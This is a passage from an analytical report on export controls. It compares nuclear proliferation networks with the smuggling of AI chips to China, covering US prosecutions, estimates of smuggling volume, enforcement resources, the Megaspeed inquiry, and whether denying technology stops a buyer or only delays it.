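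How much Pakistan's government knew is still unclear. The government denied authorising the sales, while Khan variously said that he had permission and that the network had acted without him. Neither offered proof. Albright thought that some senior officials had supported the transfers to North Korea, but that the government had not approved those to Libya or most of those to Iran. Better policing in Pakistan might have stopped sales made without the government's knowledge, but not sales that senior officials wanted.

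Governments have also given nuclear help directly, in which case the buyer may not need to smuggle. At the same event, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued that states do this for countries with which they share an enemy. The Soviet Union supplied China with designs and key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1958 to 1960. China, worried about India, later gave Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs.

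Albright thought a network as wide as Khan's was hard to organise and therefore rare. But its members worked mostly for profit and had no strict hierarchy, and he warned that mid-level participants could start again. Wood and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2008, noting that parts of the black market had survived and that people with the right technical skills were for hire.

### Iraq's purchases before 1991

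Iraq relied on foreign expertise as well as foreign goods. It began a secret centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987 but made little progress until several disaffected German engineers helped it build a modified version of an old Urenco centrifuge. Iraq tested the machine just before the Gulf War began in January 1991.

Iraq imported unlisted industrial goods for its nuclear programme, and engineers' knowledge made those goods more useful. The 1992 dual-use list covered many such goods and related technology, but governments can inspect a shipment of machine tools much more easily than they can monitor what engineers tell each other.

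### Smuggled chips in the American courts

American prosecutions provide the most detailed public evidence about smuggled AI chips, but much of it consists of allegations in complaints and indictments, and the defendants are presumed innocent. A guilty plea is an admission in court, though it binds only the person who makes it.

**Houston.** On October 10, 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Over about eight months, Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips using false paperwork. They received more than $50 million from China to help pay for the scheme.

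Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in the same investigation. Prosecutors allege that intermediaries bought chips by claiming that the customers were in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence. Gong's workers then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, and the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. When the department announced the case in December 2025, neither man had been convicted.

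The largest case concerns servers from an American manufacturer, unnamed in the indictment but widely believed to be Super Micro of California. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Wally Liaw, along with a manager in Taiwan, Steven Chang, and a broker, Willy Sun. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for itself. Prosecutors say a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

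The department says that "massive quantities" of the goods went to China, but it gives a figure only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there. News reports often go further and treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. The intermediary accounted for about 5% of Super Micro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

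The defendants allegedly deceived inspectors with thousands of non-working replicas. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025, but prosecutors say the real ones had already gone to China. Prosecutors also say that Sun and others switched serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department inspection that December. If so, inspectors can't confirm that the chips are there just by counting servers.

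AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026. He will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

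On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth man, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao, to the case, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) reports that they accuse Shao of paying for servers and arranging their shipment to China, partly for the Singapore company Megaspeed. The department says one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If the charges are true, some of the buyers were close to the military users that the controls are meant to exclude.

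**Los Angeles.** Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, was arrested on October 1, 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that Lui allegedly sold servers to the Chinese government. Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026) reports that prosecutors say the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes the separate arrest of Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, whom prosecutors accuse of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

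**Tampa.** In November 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges against four people in a much smaller scheme, which allegedly used a real-estate company as the buyer. Prosecutors say 400 A100s reached China and officers stopped two later shipments, according to The Edge Singapore. The scheme also involved ten supercomputers and 50 H200s, and all the goods together were worth about $3.9 million, according to Tom's Hardware (*Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*). A Tampa man who had used the fake real-estate office pleaded guilty (Axelbank 2026, *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*).

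Some attempts fail before any goods leave the country. In October 2023, a man ordered 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, on behalf of a supposed Thai company, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*. He certified that the servers were not for China. Prosecutors later charged him and two others with conspiracy.

EconoTimes reported that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips had entered China.

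The approximate chip numbers in the table are the amounts divided by $34,000, the H100's release price. Servers contain other expensive parts, and newer chips cost more, so the true numbers are probably lower. The number for the Taiwanese case is based on eight chips per server, a common design.

| Case | Amount | Approximate chips | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million, exported or attempted | 4,700 | Both pleaded guilty |
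| Super Micro servers, a few weeks in 2025 | At least $510 million | 15,000 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large, one newly charged |
| Lui | More than $300 million | 8,800 | Charged |
| Geng and Yang | Tens of millions of dollars | Up to 3,000 | Arrested on a complaint |
| Tampa | 400 A100s | 400 | At least one guilty plea |
| The supposed Thai order | 600 servers with controlled chips | None delivered | Three people charged |
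| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 servers | 590 | Nine people charged |

The amounts total about $1 billion, or roughly 30,000 chips. If all $2.5 billion worth of the Super Micro servers went to China, that case alone could account for up to 74,000 chips. Guilty pleas cover only part of this, and some of the remaining charges may fail. EconoTimes reviewed five American cases and reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one of them.

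### Estimating the total

Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators discover. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, published in October 2023 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tried to estimate the rest before most of these cases began. Its best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips, and possibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. The evidence was thin, and included reports from markets in Shenzhen and a video of someone with four H100s.

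CNAS also estimated how many chips smugglers could obtain each year if they made a concerted effort. It studied where smugglers could buy chips, how they could move them into China and how much enforcement BIS could afford. It then simulated the two large-scale routes it considered most likely, varying assumptions such as the smugglers' success rate.

| Estimate | Chips per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
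| Smuggling in 2023 | Hundreds, possibly low thousands | Market reports and judgement |
| A concerted effort, central estimate | Thousands to tens of thousands | Study of routes and enforcement, with simulations |
| A concerted effort, full range | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands | Simulations under various plausible assumptions |

The top of the range was about 4 percent of the AI chips that CNAS expected the world to produce in 2025. The forecast covered what smugglers could do and didn't measure actual smuggling. CNAS warned that many of the inputs were subjective and that the results mainly showed that large-scale smuggling was plausible.

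The later cases make the bottom of that range hard to believe. If the allegation about Super Micro servers is true, one group moved up to 15,000 chips in a few weeks, which is already within the central estimate for a year. The cases provide much less evidence about the top of the range. Reaching 200,000 chips in a year would take about 13 shipments of that size, and investigators might have missed most of them.

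The estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators find. If the 30,000 chips in the table are half of what smugglers moved over roughly two years, the true total is 60,000, or about 30,000 a year. If they are only a tenth, it is 300,000, or about 150,000 a year. The court records don't show which share is closer to the truth.

CNAS expected smuggling to grow because Chinese demand for computing power would rise, the gap between legal and restricted chips would widen, and more controlled chips around the world would give smugglers more places to buy them. These reasons mostly still apply. Since January 2026, case-by-case licensing of the H200 has given some buyers a legal alternative to smuggling, but they still can't legally import the newer B200 or B300.

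### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia doesn't have to get them past customs. It also generally didn't need an American licence until the November 2026 rule restricted large rentals.

Nuclear technology has no close equivalent to this. A country can pay a foreign plant to enrich its uranium, but it can't use the uranium until someone ships it home, and the supplier can attach conditions to the shipment. By contrast, a developer can train a model abroad and download the result. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights is a 70-gigabyte file, which fits on a memory stick.

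If a developer in Shanghai rents all 5,000 H100s in the Johor data centre, it gets as much computing power as a smuggler who brings $170 million worth of chips into China. At full speed, those chips could do the estimated computation used to train Grok 4 in about 19 months. The developer doesn't have to buy the chips or risk customs officers seizing them. But the data centre's operator can cut off its access and may be able to see some of what it is doing.

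The scale of this renting is harder to estimate than the scale of smuggling. Trade statistics don't record it because no goods cross a border, and BIS had no licences to count because renting didn't require them. An investigator who finds that a server is missing can tell how many chips it held, but a rented server stays where it is supposed to be, so checking its location doesn't reveal the rental.

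A count of rented chips would also be misleading without the length of each rental. A developer that uses 12,000 chips for one month gets as much computing as one that uses 1,000 for a year. The right measure is the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use, and only the operators have those records.

Chips may also pass through several owners before anyone rents them. In November 2026 CBS News reported that American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A sale inside the United States isn't an export, so Nvidia doesn't need an export licence to supply the American company. The Southeast Asian company might then use the chips itself, rent them to a Chinese customer or ship them to China, and the lease or sale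 alone isn't enough to tell which it did.

### What a leak of 1 or 10 percent means

Losing the same percentage of goods can have very different consequences for uranium and AI chips. About 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium counts as enough for one bomb, while a leading AI project may need 100,000 chips or more. Suppose the world's suppliers are guarding a million H100s and highly enriched uranium that contains 2,500 kilograms of uranium-235. A 1% loss of each would be about enough uranium for one bomb, but only 10,000 chips, at most a tenth of what the AI project may need.

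| Leak | Uranium-235 | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 25 kg, enough for one bomb | 10,000, a tenth of a 100,000-chip cluster |
| 10 percent | 250 kg, enough for ten bombs | 100,000, one whole cluster |

A 1 percent leak of the uranium could be enough for a country's first nuclear weapon, which the controls exist to prevent. A developer with 1 percent of the chips would be able to train large models, but much more slowly. At full rated speed, 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to do the computation behind Grok 4, while 100,000 would need about a month. Chip controls can therefore work despite more leakage if their purpose is to keep a rival from training the largest models.

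Chip controls can tolerate much less leakage if their purpose is to keep AI away from military users altogether. A single H100 can run a trained model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, so a few hundred smuggled chips could serve many users. A leak of 0.1 percent, or 1,000 chips, might be plenty for military users.

As the number of chips abroad grows, the same rate of leakage supplies more of them to barred buyers. CNAS estimated that about a million controlled chips were in use outside the United States in 2023, and considered a future total of ten million, at which a 1 percent leak would supply 100,000 chips. Because the largest training runs are also growing, 100,000 older chips may by then be too few to compete with the leading developers. They would still be enough for a buyer whose needs stay the same, such as a weapons laboratory running simulations.

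Stolen uranium also stays useful for longer than smuggled chips do. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a country can collect small amounts over decades until it has enough. Chips wear out faster, and CNAS estimated that about 5 percent of A100s in heavy use would fail each year. At that rate, about 7,700 of 10,000 smuggled chips would still work after five years, and by then newer chips would have made them a poor choice for training.

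Smugglers in the nuclear cases mostly dealt in equipment, though, and even a small amount of smuggled equipment can do lasting harm because it keeps producing restricted material. Libya's 6,000 centrifuges would have produced enriched uranium year after year. A few smuggled chipmaking machines may matter for the same reason.

Large leaks are at least easier to detect. CNAS calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check at random to be 90 percent sure of finding at least one missing chip:

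number of checks = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − share missing)

If 10,000 chips out of a million are missing, each check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. After 229 checks, the chance of having found nothing falls to 10 percent. If 100,000 are missing, 22 checks are enough.

A missing bomb's worth of uranium can be much harder to find by sampling. If the 2,500 kilograms are in 100 equal containers and one has disappeared, inspectors have to check 90 of them to have a 90 percent chance of discovering the loss. This is why nuclear inspectors try to account for nearly everything, while chip inspectors could learn a lot from a small sample. But the sample is useful only if chip inspectors can recognise a fake. If a convincing replica replaced every missing chip, they would find nothing wrong in any of the 229 checks.

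## Why enforcement falls short

A missing chip gives investigators a lead, but they still have to find out who moved it and show that this person knew where it was going. Prosecutors then need a defendant within reach of an American court, and the penalty has to be heavy enough to deter other smugglers.

### A smuggler's calculation

Suppose a trader buys 1,000 H100s for $34 million and sells them in China at a 50 percent mark-up, for a profit of $17 million. If the authorities catch and punish the trader, the fine is twice the value of the goods, or $68 million. Apart from the H100's release price, every number in this example is invented for illustration. Smuggling pays on average if:

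chance of a penalty × size of the penalty < profit

Several steps must succeed before anyone pays a penalty. Suppose investigators notice half of such shipments, prosecutors bring charges over 40 percent of those, and courts punish half of the people charged. The chance of a penalty is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent, and the expected penalty is $6.8 million, well below the profit.

| Change to the example | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Does smuggling pay? |
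|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 percent | $6.8 million | Yes |
| Investigators notice every shipment | 20 percent | $13.6 million | Yes |
| Prosecutors charge 80 percent of noticed cases | 20 percent | $13.6 million | Yes |
| Both of these | 40 percent | $27.2 million | No |
| The fine is three times as large | 10 percent | $20.4 million | No |
| Investigations stall | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Even perfect detection wouldn't deter this trader unless more of the cases led to charges. Larger fines don't require more investigators, but a court can't collect more than the defendant owns, and a smuggler can buy through a shell company with few assets. Prison is a stronger threat to such people if the authorities can arrest them, but Steven Chang, the manager in Taiwan whom prosecutors charged in the Super Micro case, is still at large.

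If customs officers seize a shipment, the buyer in China loses money but can hire another trader and offer more. At a mark-up of 100 percent, the trader's profit would be $34 million, and the chance of a penalty would have to exceed 50 percent to deter the sale.

### Staff and money

In fiscal 2026, the year to September, BIS had $122 million and 299 positions for enforcement, and 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas. Kessler (2026), the agency's head, gave Congress these figures in *FY27 BIS Budget*. He said the agency's investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

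The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has 25 officials overseas to police a large trade. Nvidia's revenue from Singapore alone reached $23.7 billion in the year to January 2025, ten times that of two years earlier, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia counted these sales by where it billed the customer, so much of the equipment may have gone to other countries, which makes it harder to track. If the 25 officials made all of the roughly 1,000 end-use checks BIS carries out each year, each would make about 40, covering every kind of dual-use good. CNAS found that only about a tenth of the checks in 2021 took place before BIS decided on the licence, when it could still refuse the sale.

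BIS has grown, but so has its workload. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. GAO recommended that the Commerce Department start long-term workforce planning, and the department agreed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested at least $158 million for enforcement in fiscal 2026, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), but received $122 million. The administration now wants $301 million for 2027, which would pay for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas.

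Anyone with enough time can find traces of some smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The group also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, bundled into larger contracts. These amounts are small compared with the alleged Super Micro scheme, but C4ADS believes they almost certainly understate the flow.

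### Who profits from a sale

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Each earns money on the sale and may know only the next buyer. A distributor that questions a buyer can lose the order to one that doesn't, much as a supplier country can lose a sale to a less strict country.

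Transit countries have a similar problem. Singapore and Malaysia earn income from trading chips and hosting data centres, while the military danger that worries Washington mostly threatens other countries. American export rules are also not part of their law. Both countries have a reason to cooperate, since they want to keep buying American chips, and Singapore brought fraud charges in a case over Nvidia chips in February 2025. But fraud charges require deception, so a trader who deceives nobody in Singapore may face little risk of prosecution there.

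The conflict also exists within the US government. The Commerce Department promotes American exports through the International Trade Administration and polices them through BIS. In fiscal 2026 Congress gave the International Trade Administration $582 million and BIS $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, though part of the International Trade Administration's money pays for protecting American companies from unfair foreign competition. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who defended reopening sales of the H20 to China, also oversees the people who investigate illegal sales there.

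Britain's Department of Trade was in a similar position in 1978, when Pakistan was buying inverters for its centrifuges. Stewart quotes an official there who accepted controls in October but whose misgivings about the effect on other trade were still "as strong" as in September. The official called it essential to persuade other supplier countries to follow Britain's example, and wanted to review progress once the first of them had replied.

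This condition made sense for security, because Pakistan could otherwise buy elsewhere, and it also protected British manufacturers from losing orders to foreign rivals. Another British official said that treating every order as sensitive would "seriously penalize British exports", while accepting any reasonable explanation would let some goods reach weapons programmes. A trade department can therefore have both good arguments for caution about restricting exports and a commercial reason to make them, and outsiders will find it hard to tell how much each influenced its position.

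### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, grew out of 7Road, a Chinese games business with ties to the state. Bloomberg and The New York Times reported that it became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS. That would be enough to buy about 135,000 H100s at their release price. Thairath Online, citing Bloomberg, reported that the imports were worth thousands of times the company's cash on hand and that Megaspeed did not explain who paid for them.

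According to Tom's Hardware, BIS officers inspected a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in late 2024 and reportedly found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates. The servers could have been left packed because the company meant to ship them on to China, or because the building wasn't ready.

BIS had opened an investigation that year. According to a November 16 joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June they visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month.

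In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton asked Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed. Senator Cotton's office (2025) cited a press report that the chips had passed through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under American sanctions, and that Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier. According to CryptoRank, Nvidia nevertheless told CNBC that it had visited several sites again that week and found "a small commercial cloud" of a kind the export rules allowed.

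Bloomberg later reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the data centres, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. This gap is more serious evidence than the crates, though some chips could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia didn't visit. The New York Times also reported that Megaspeed's chips appeared to be serving Chinese customers remotely. Such remote access was generally legal before the November 2026 rule, so it wouldn't by itself show smuggling.

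Megaspeed denies the allegations. In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with American inspections and hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could settle much of the question if somebody independent compared the serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records, but the law firm works for Megaspeed.

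Accounts differ over how the government handled the case. The two departments say that the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June visit, but they don't say when. The New York Times, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), reported that the Commerce investigators' work stopped suddenly in late 2025. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had emailed the agents for information about the inquiry and told them that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them. Companies often talk to investigators, but the agents were alarmed that Teter had invoked their superior. The newspaper's sources said officials then moved the case to the Justice Department to keep it from being compromised.

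Enforcement is difficult once chips leave the United States, because officials must establish who is using them and where. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

By November 11, 2026, nobody had reported charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). In December, about two years after BIS officers had seen the crates, prosecutors accused Shuwei Shao, the businessman they added to the Super Micro case, of acting partly for Megaspeed.

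### Complaints from inside the Commerce Department

On December 3, 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) alleged that dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, according to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Investigators reportedly became so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI.

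The department had defended its record in the joint statement of November 16, which came before this report but after earlier press coverage of the Megaspeed inquiry. It credited the investigation to the "excellent work" of the department under Lutnick. It also said that under the Trump administration prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, and that penalties had risen eighteen-fold. In July, Kessler had put penalties at $16 million for 2024 and $324 million for 2025.

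The penalties are weak evidence against the allegation. Kessler named three large settlements from the previous year, totaling $383 million. They concerned chipmaking equipment, chip-design software, and a mix of micro-electronics and automotive software, so they don't show that investigations into smuggled AI chips were progressing. The 17 defendants are better evidence because they show that chip cases reached court. But the Justice Department brings criminal charges, and some of its cases could have come from the FBI, which is where the frustrated investigators say they went.

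The allegation relies largely on current and former officials, some of whom may have lost policy arguments or left on bad terms. Investigations can also stall because the evidence is thin or the staff are busy, and Kessler's testimony supports the explanation that staff are busy. Internal records could show who stopped particular cases and why. Democrats on two House committees asked Lutnick for such records on Megaspeed by December 1, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

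### The hearing of December 3

Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on the day CBS published its report. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips". He had not acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

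Jensen Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that to his belief the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This assurance is narrow, because a seller can have "knowledge" of a diversion under the export rules even if it prefers to believe the customer. In the Megaspeed case, investigators would therefore want to find out what warning signs Nvidia's staff had seen before June 2025.

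Huang also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on export controls. These changes may improve its checks, but they don't remove its conflict of interest.

In Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked why the government had, in her view, let Nvidia put profit first. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

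### More staff

Extra staff would help BIS notice more shipments and finish more investigations, and the smuggler's calculation suggests it needs to do both. Lutnick told Congress in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call (2026). The $324 million of penalties in 2025 exceeds the $301 million the administration wants for enforcement in 2027. But the largest fines come from big companies that can pay them. If Congress judged agents by the money they brought in, the agents would have a reason to neglect shell companies, where much of the smuggling happens. And if the former officials are right about interference, many of the cases new agents open could stall.

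In 2023 CNAS proposed a cheaper way to detect large losses of chips. Every two weeks BIS would pick chips at random from a registry and give their owners a short deadline to mail them to the nearest American trade office. Staff there would check each chip's identity and look for tampering, then return it within a day or two. The deadline would be too short for an owner to retrieve a chip from China unnoticed.

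If inspectors held the chip itself, it would also be harder to pass off a replica like those that allegedly fooled inspectors in the Super Micro case. CNAS estimated that a programme able to handle up to 30,000 inspections would cost about $11 million a year, or 9 percent of the 2026 enforcement budget. An inspection that found a chip missing would still give investigators only a lead.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

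A reward scheme would pay people who report smuggling a share of the resulting fine. Large smuggling operations need many helpers, such as the workers who allegedly relabelled chips in the Houston case, and any of them might notice something wrong. If the reward were a tenth of the fine, an informant in the illustrative case would receive $6.8 million, probably far more than a warehouse worker earns from keeping quiet. The reward would also make it riskier for smugglers to recruit helpers.

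The scheme would work less well when the government can't collect a fine, as with a bankrupt shell company or a fugitive, because there would be no money to share with the informant. An informant in China might also face danger that no reward would justify. Kessler's investigators already have more leads than they can follow, so rewards would mostly add to the backlog unless BIS hired more people to check the tips.

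### Know-your-customer duties

A know-your-customer duty requires a seller to find out who is buying and whether the order makes sense, much as banks have to check their clients. Alan Hao Hsu's shell company in Houston bought thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo, a large reseller, according to The Wire China. A visit to the company's premises might have led Lenovo to ask where it planned to run the chips.

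Sellers could also ask a customer on Megaspeed's scale for its power contracts and compare them with its orders. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 135,000 of them would need roughly 95 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. American officials noticed that Megaspeed's imports didn't match its disclosed data-centre capacity, but only after the company had bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

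CNAS suggested requiring large exporters to visit the end user, have staff in the United States approve the sale, and oblige the customer by contract to get any necessary licence before reselling. BIS could review each end user once and then allow further shipments, which would limit the paperwork for honest buyers. The November 2026 rule already includes some similar duties.

These duties use information that sellers have and BIS lacks, and they cost the government little. But a seller that expects a large order may check the buyer only as carefully as the rule requires. Nvidia described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud based on its visits to the company, so BIS would have to penalise sellers for careless checks as well as for skipped ones.

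## Whether denial stops a determined buyer or only delays it

Even if every supplier refuses and no smuggler gets through, a barred buyer can still try to make the goods at home. A refusal can affect such a buyer in four ways, and more than one can occur in the same case.

| Effect | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The buyer never gets the capability | It wanted the capability, could not import or make a part, and gave up for that reason |
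| Delay | The buyer gets it later | Records of work that stopped while engineers looked for a refused part |
| Added cost | The buyer gets it on time but pays more, or gets a worse version | Higher prices, extra staff, lower quality |
| Perverse effect | The refusal leads the buyer to build an industry it would not otherwise have built, or to build it sooner | Plans and budgets that date from the refusal and give it as the reason |

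These effects are hard to tell apart because nobody can observe what the buyer would have done without the refusal. Suppose a country starts a weapons programme in 1980, loses access to foreign parts in 1983 and finishes a bomb in 1995. If it would have finished in 1990 with those parts, the refusal delayed it by five years. If bad management would have held it up until 1995 anyway, the refusal cost it money but no time. And if the refusal made it set up its own parts industry, it may build its next ten bombs faster than an importer could. The public record could look much the same in all three cases.

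Official and academic assessments mostly conclude that denial delays a determined buyer but does not stop one. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for the US Congress, judged export controls "unlikely to stop a determined proliferant in the long run", but said they could gain time for other policies. It also warned that the benefits were hard to measure. CISSM (2023), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, reached a similar conclusion about controls since the Cold War, and added that they had spurred buyers to develop their own technology. Petrovics (2021) objects that researchers usually consider only whether a policy succeeded or failed, and so miss dangerous reactions to it.

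The Cold War export controls on the Soviet Union lasted more than forty years, but there is no agreed measure of their effect. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) quotes a CIA economist who recalled that the agency was "consistently bearish" about them, because the United States often failed to persuade other suppliers to join and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

### Centrifuges built at home

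The strongest evidence that denial does not stop a determined buyer comes from Kemp's history of centrifuge programmes in twenty countries, which drew on once-secret British and American government studies. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp, the research covered 21 programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran.

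Kemp examined what a country needs to build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design rather than a modern one. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), minimal technical and human resources had been enough in 14 countries. Kemp thought many or most of today's developing countries could muster as much. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, cites the same article as finding that 13 of the twenty countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. The two counts may measure different things, since a small programme can still have foreign help.

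By the 1960s, enriching uranium for a bomb took a far smaller plant than it had during the Second World War. A passage from Kemp's article in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) describes the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, so it would be very hard to find. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

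Kemp concluded that technology had stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, because the machines a bomb programme needed had stayed the same while ordinary workshops improved. Existing controls would not have stopped the programmes he studied.

This is good evidence that countries can do without controlled imports, but it doesn't measure how much longer they took. It also can't include governments that never began because they expected to fail. And some of the countries that succeeded, such as Italy and Sweden, were industrial states, so their success is weak evidence that a poor country with few machine shops could do the same.

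Kemp didn't propose abolishing the controls. They still restrict access to high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and they force a government to spend time on faults that an experienced supplier could have fixed. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, accepts that controls are a hurdle in this sense.

A country with centrifuges still has to make a bomb. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, warned that many countries could quickly make nuclear weapons "if they have the required fissile material". Sagan, a political scientist, complains that others repeated the warning without the condition and so exaggerated how many countries were close to a weapon. If Kemp is right, though, that condition has become much easier to meet.

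### Bad management in Libya and Iraq

Libya looks like a counterexample to Kemp. It bought a centrifuge plant from A. Q. Khan's network but never got the plant running. Iraq spent billions of dollars and tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 without making a bomb.

Kemp attributes Libya's failure, and possibly Iraq's, to political and bureaucratic institutions that couldn't run a research programme. If that is right, the two failures are weak evidence for export controls, since Libya failed even with generous imports.

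But bad management and denial can reinforce each other, as Kemp also accepts. A well-run laboratory that can't buy a bearing will test twenty designs to find one that works. A badly run one may need a finished plant and foreign technicians to operate it, and suppliers can refuse to sell that far more reliably than they can track bearings. Iraq made little headway with centrifuges until German engineers arrived. Denial may therefore stop a determined buyer that is incompetent, though it only delays a competent one.

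### What foreign help adds

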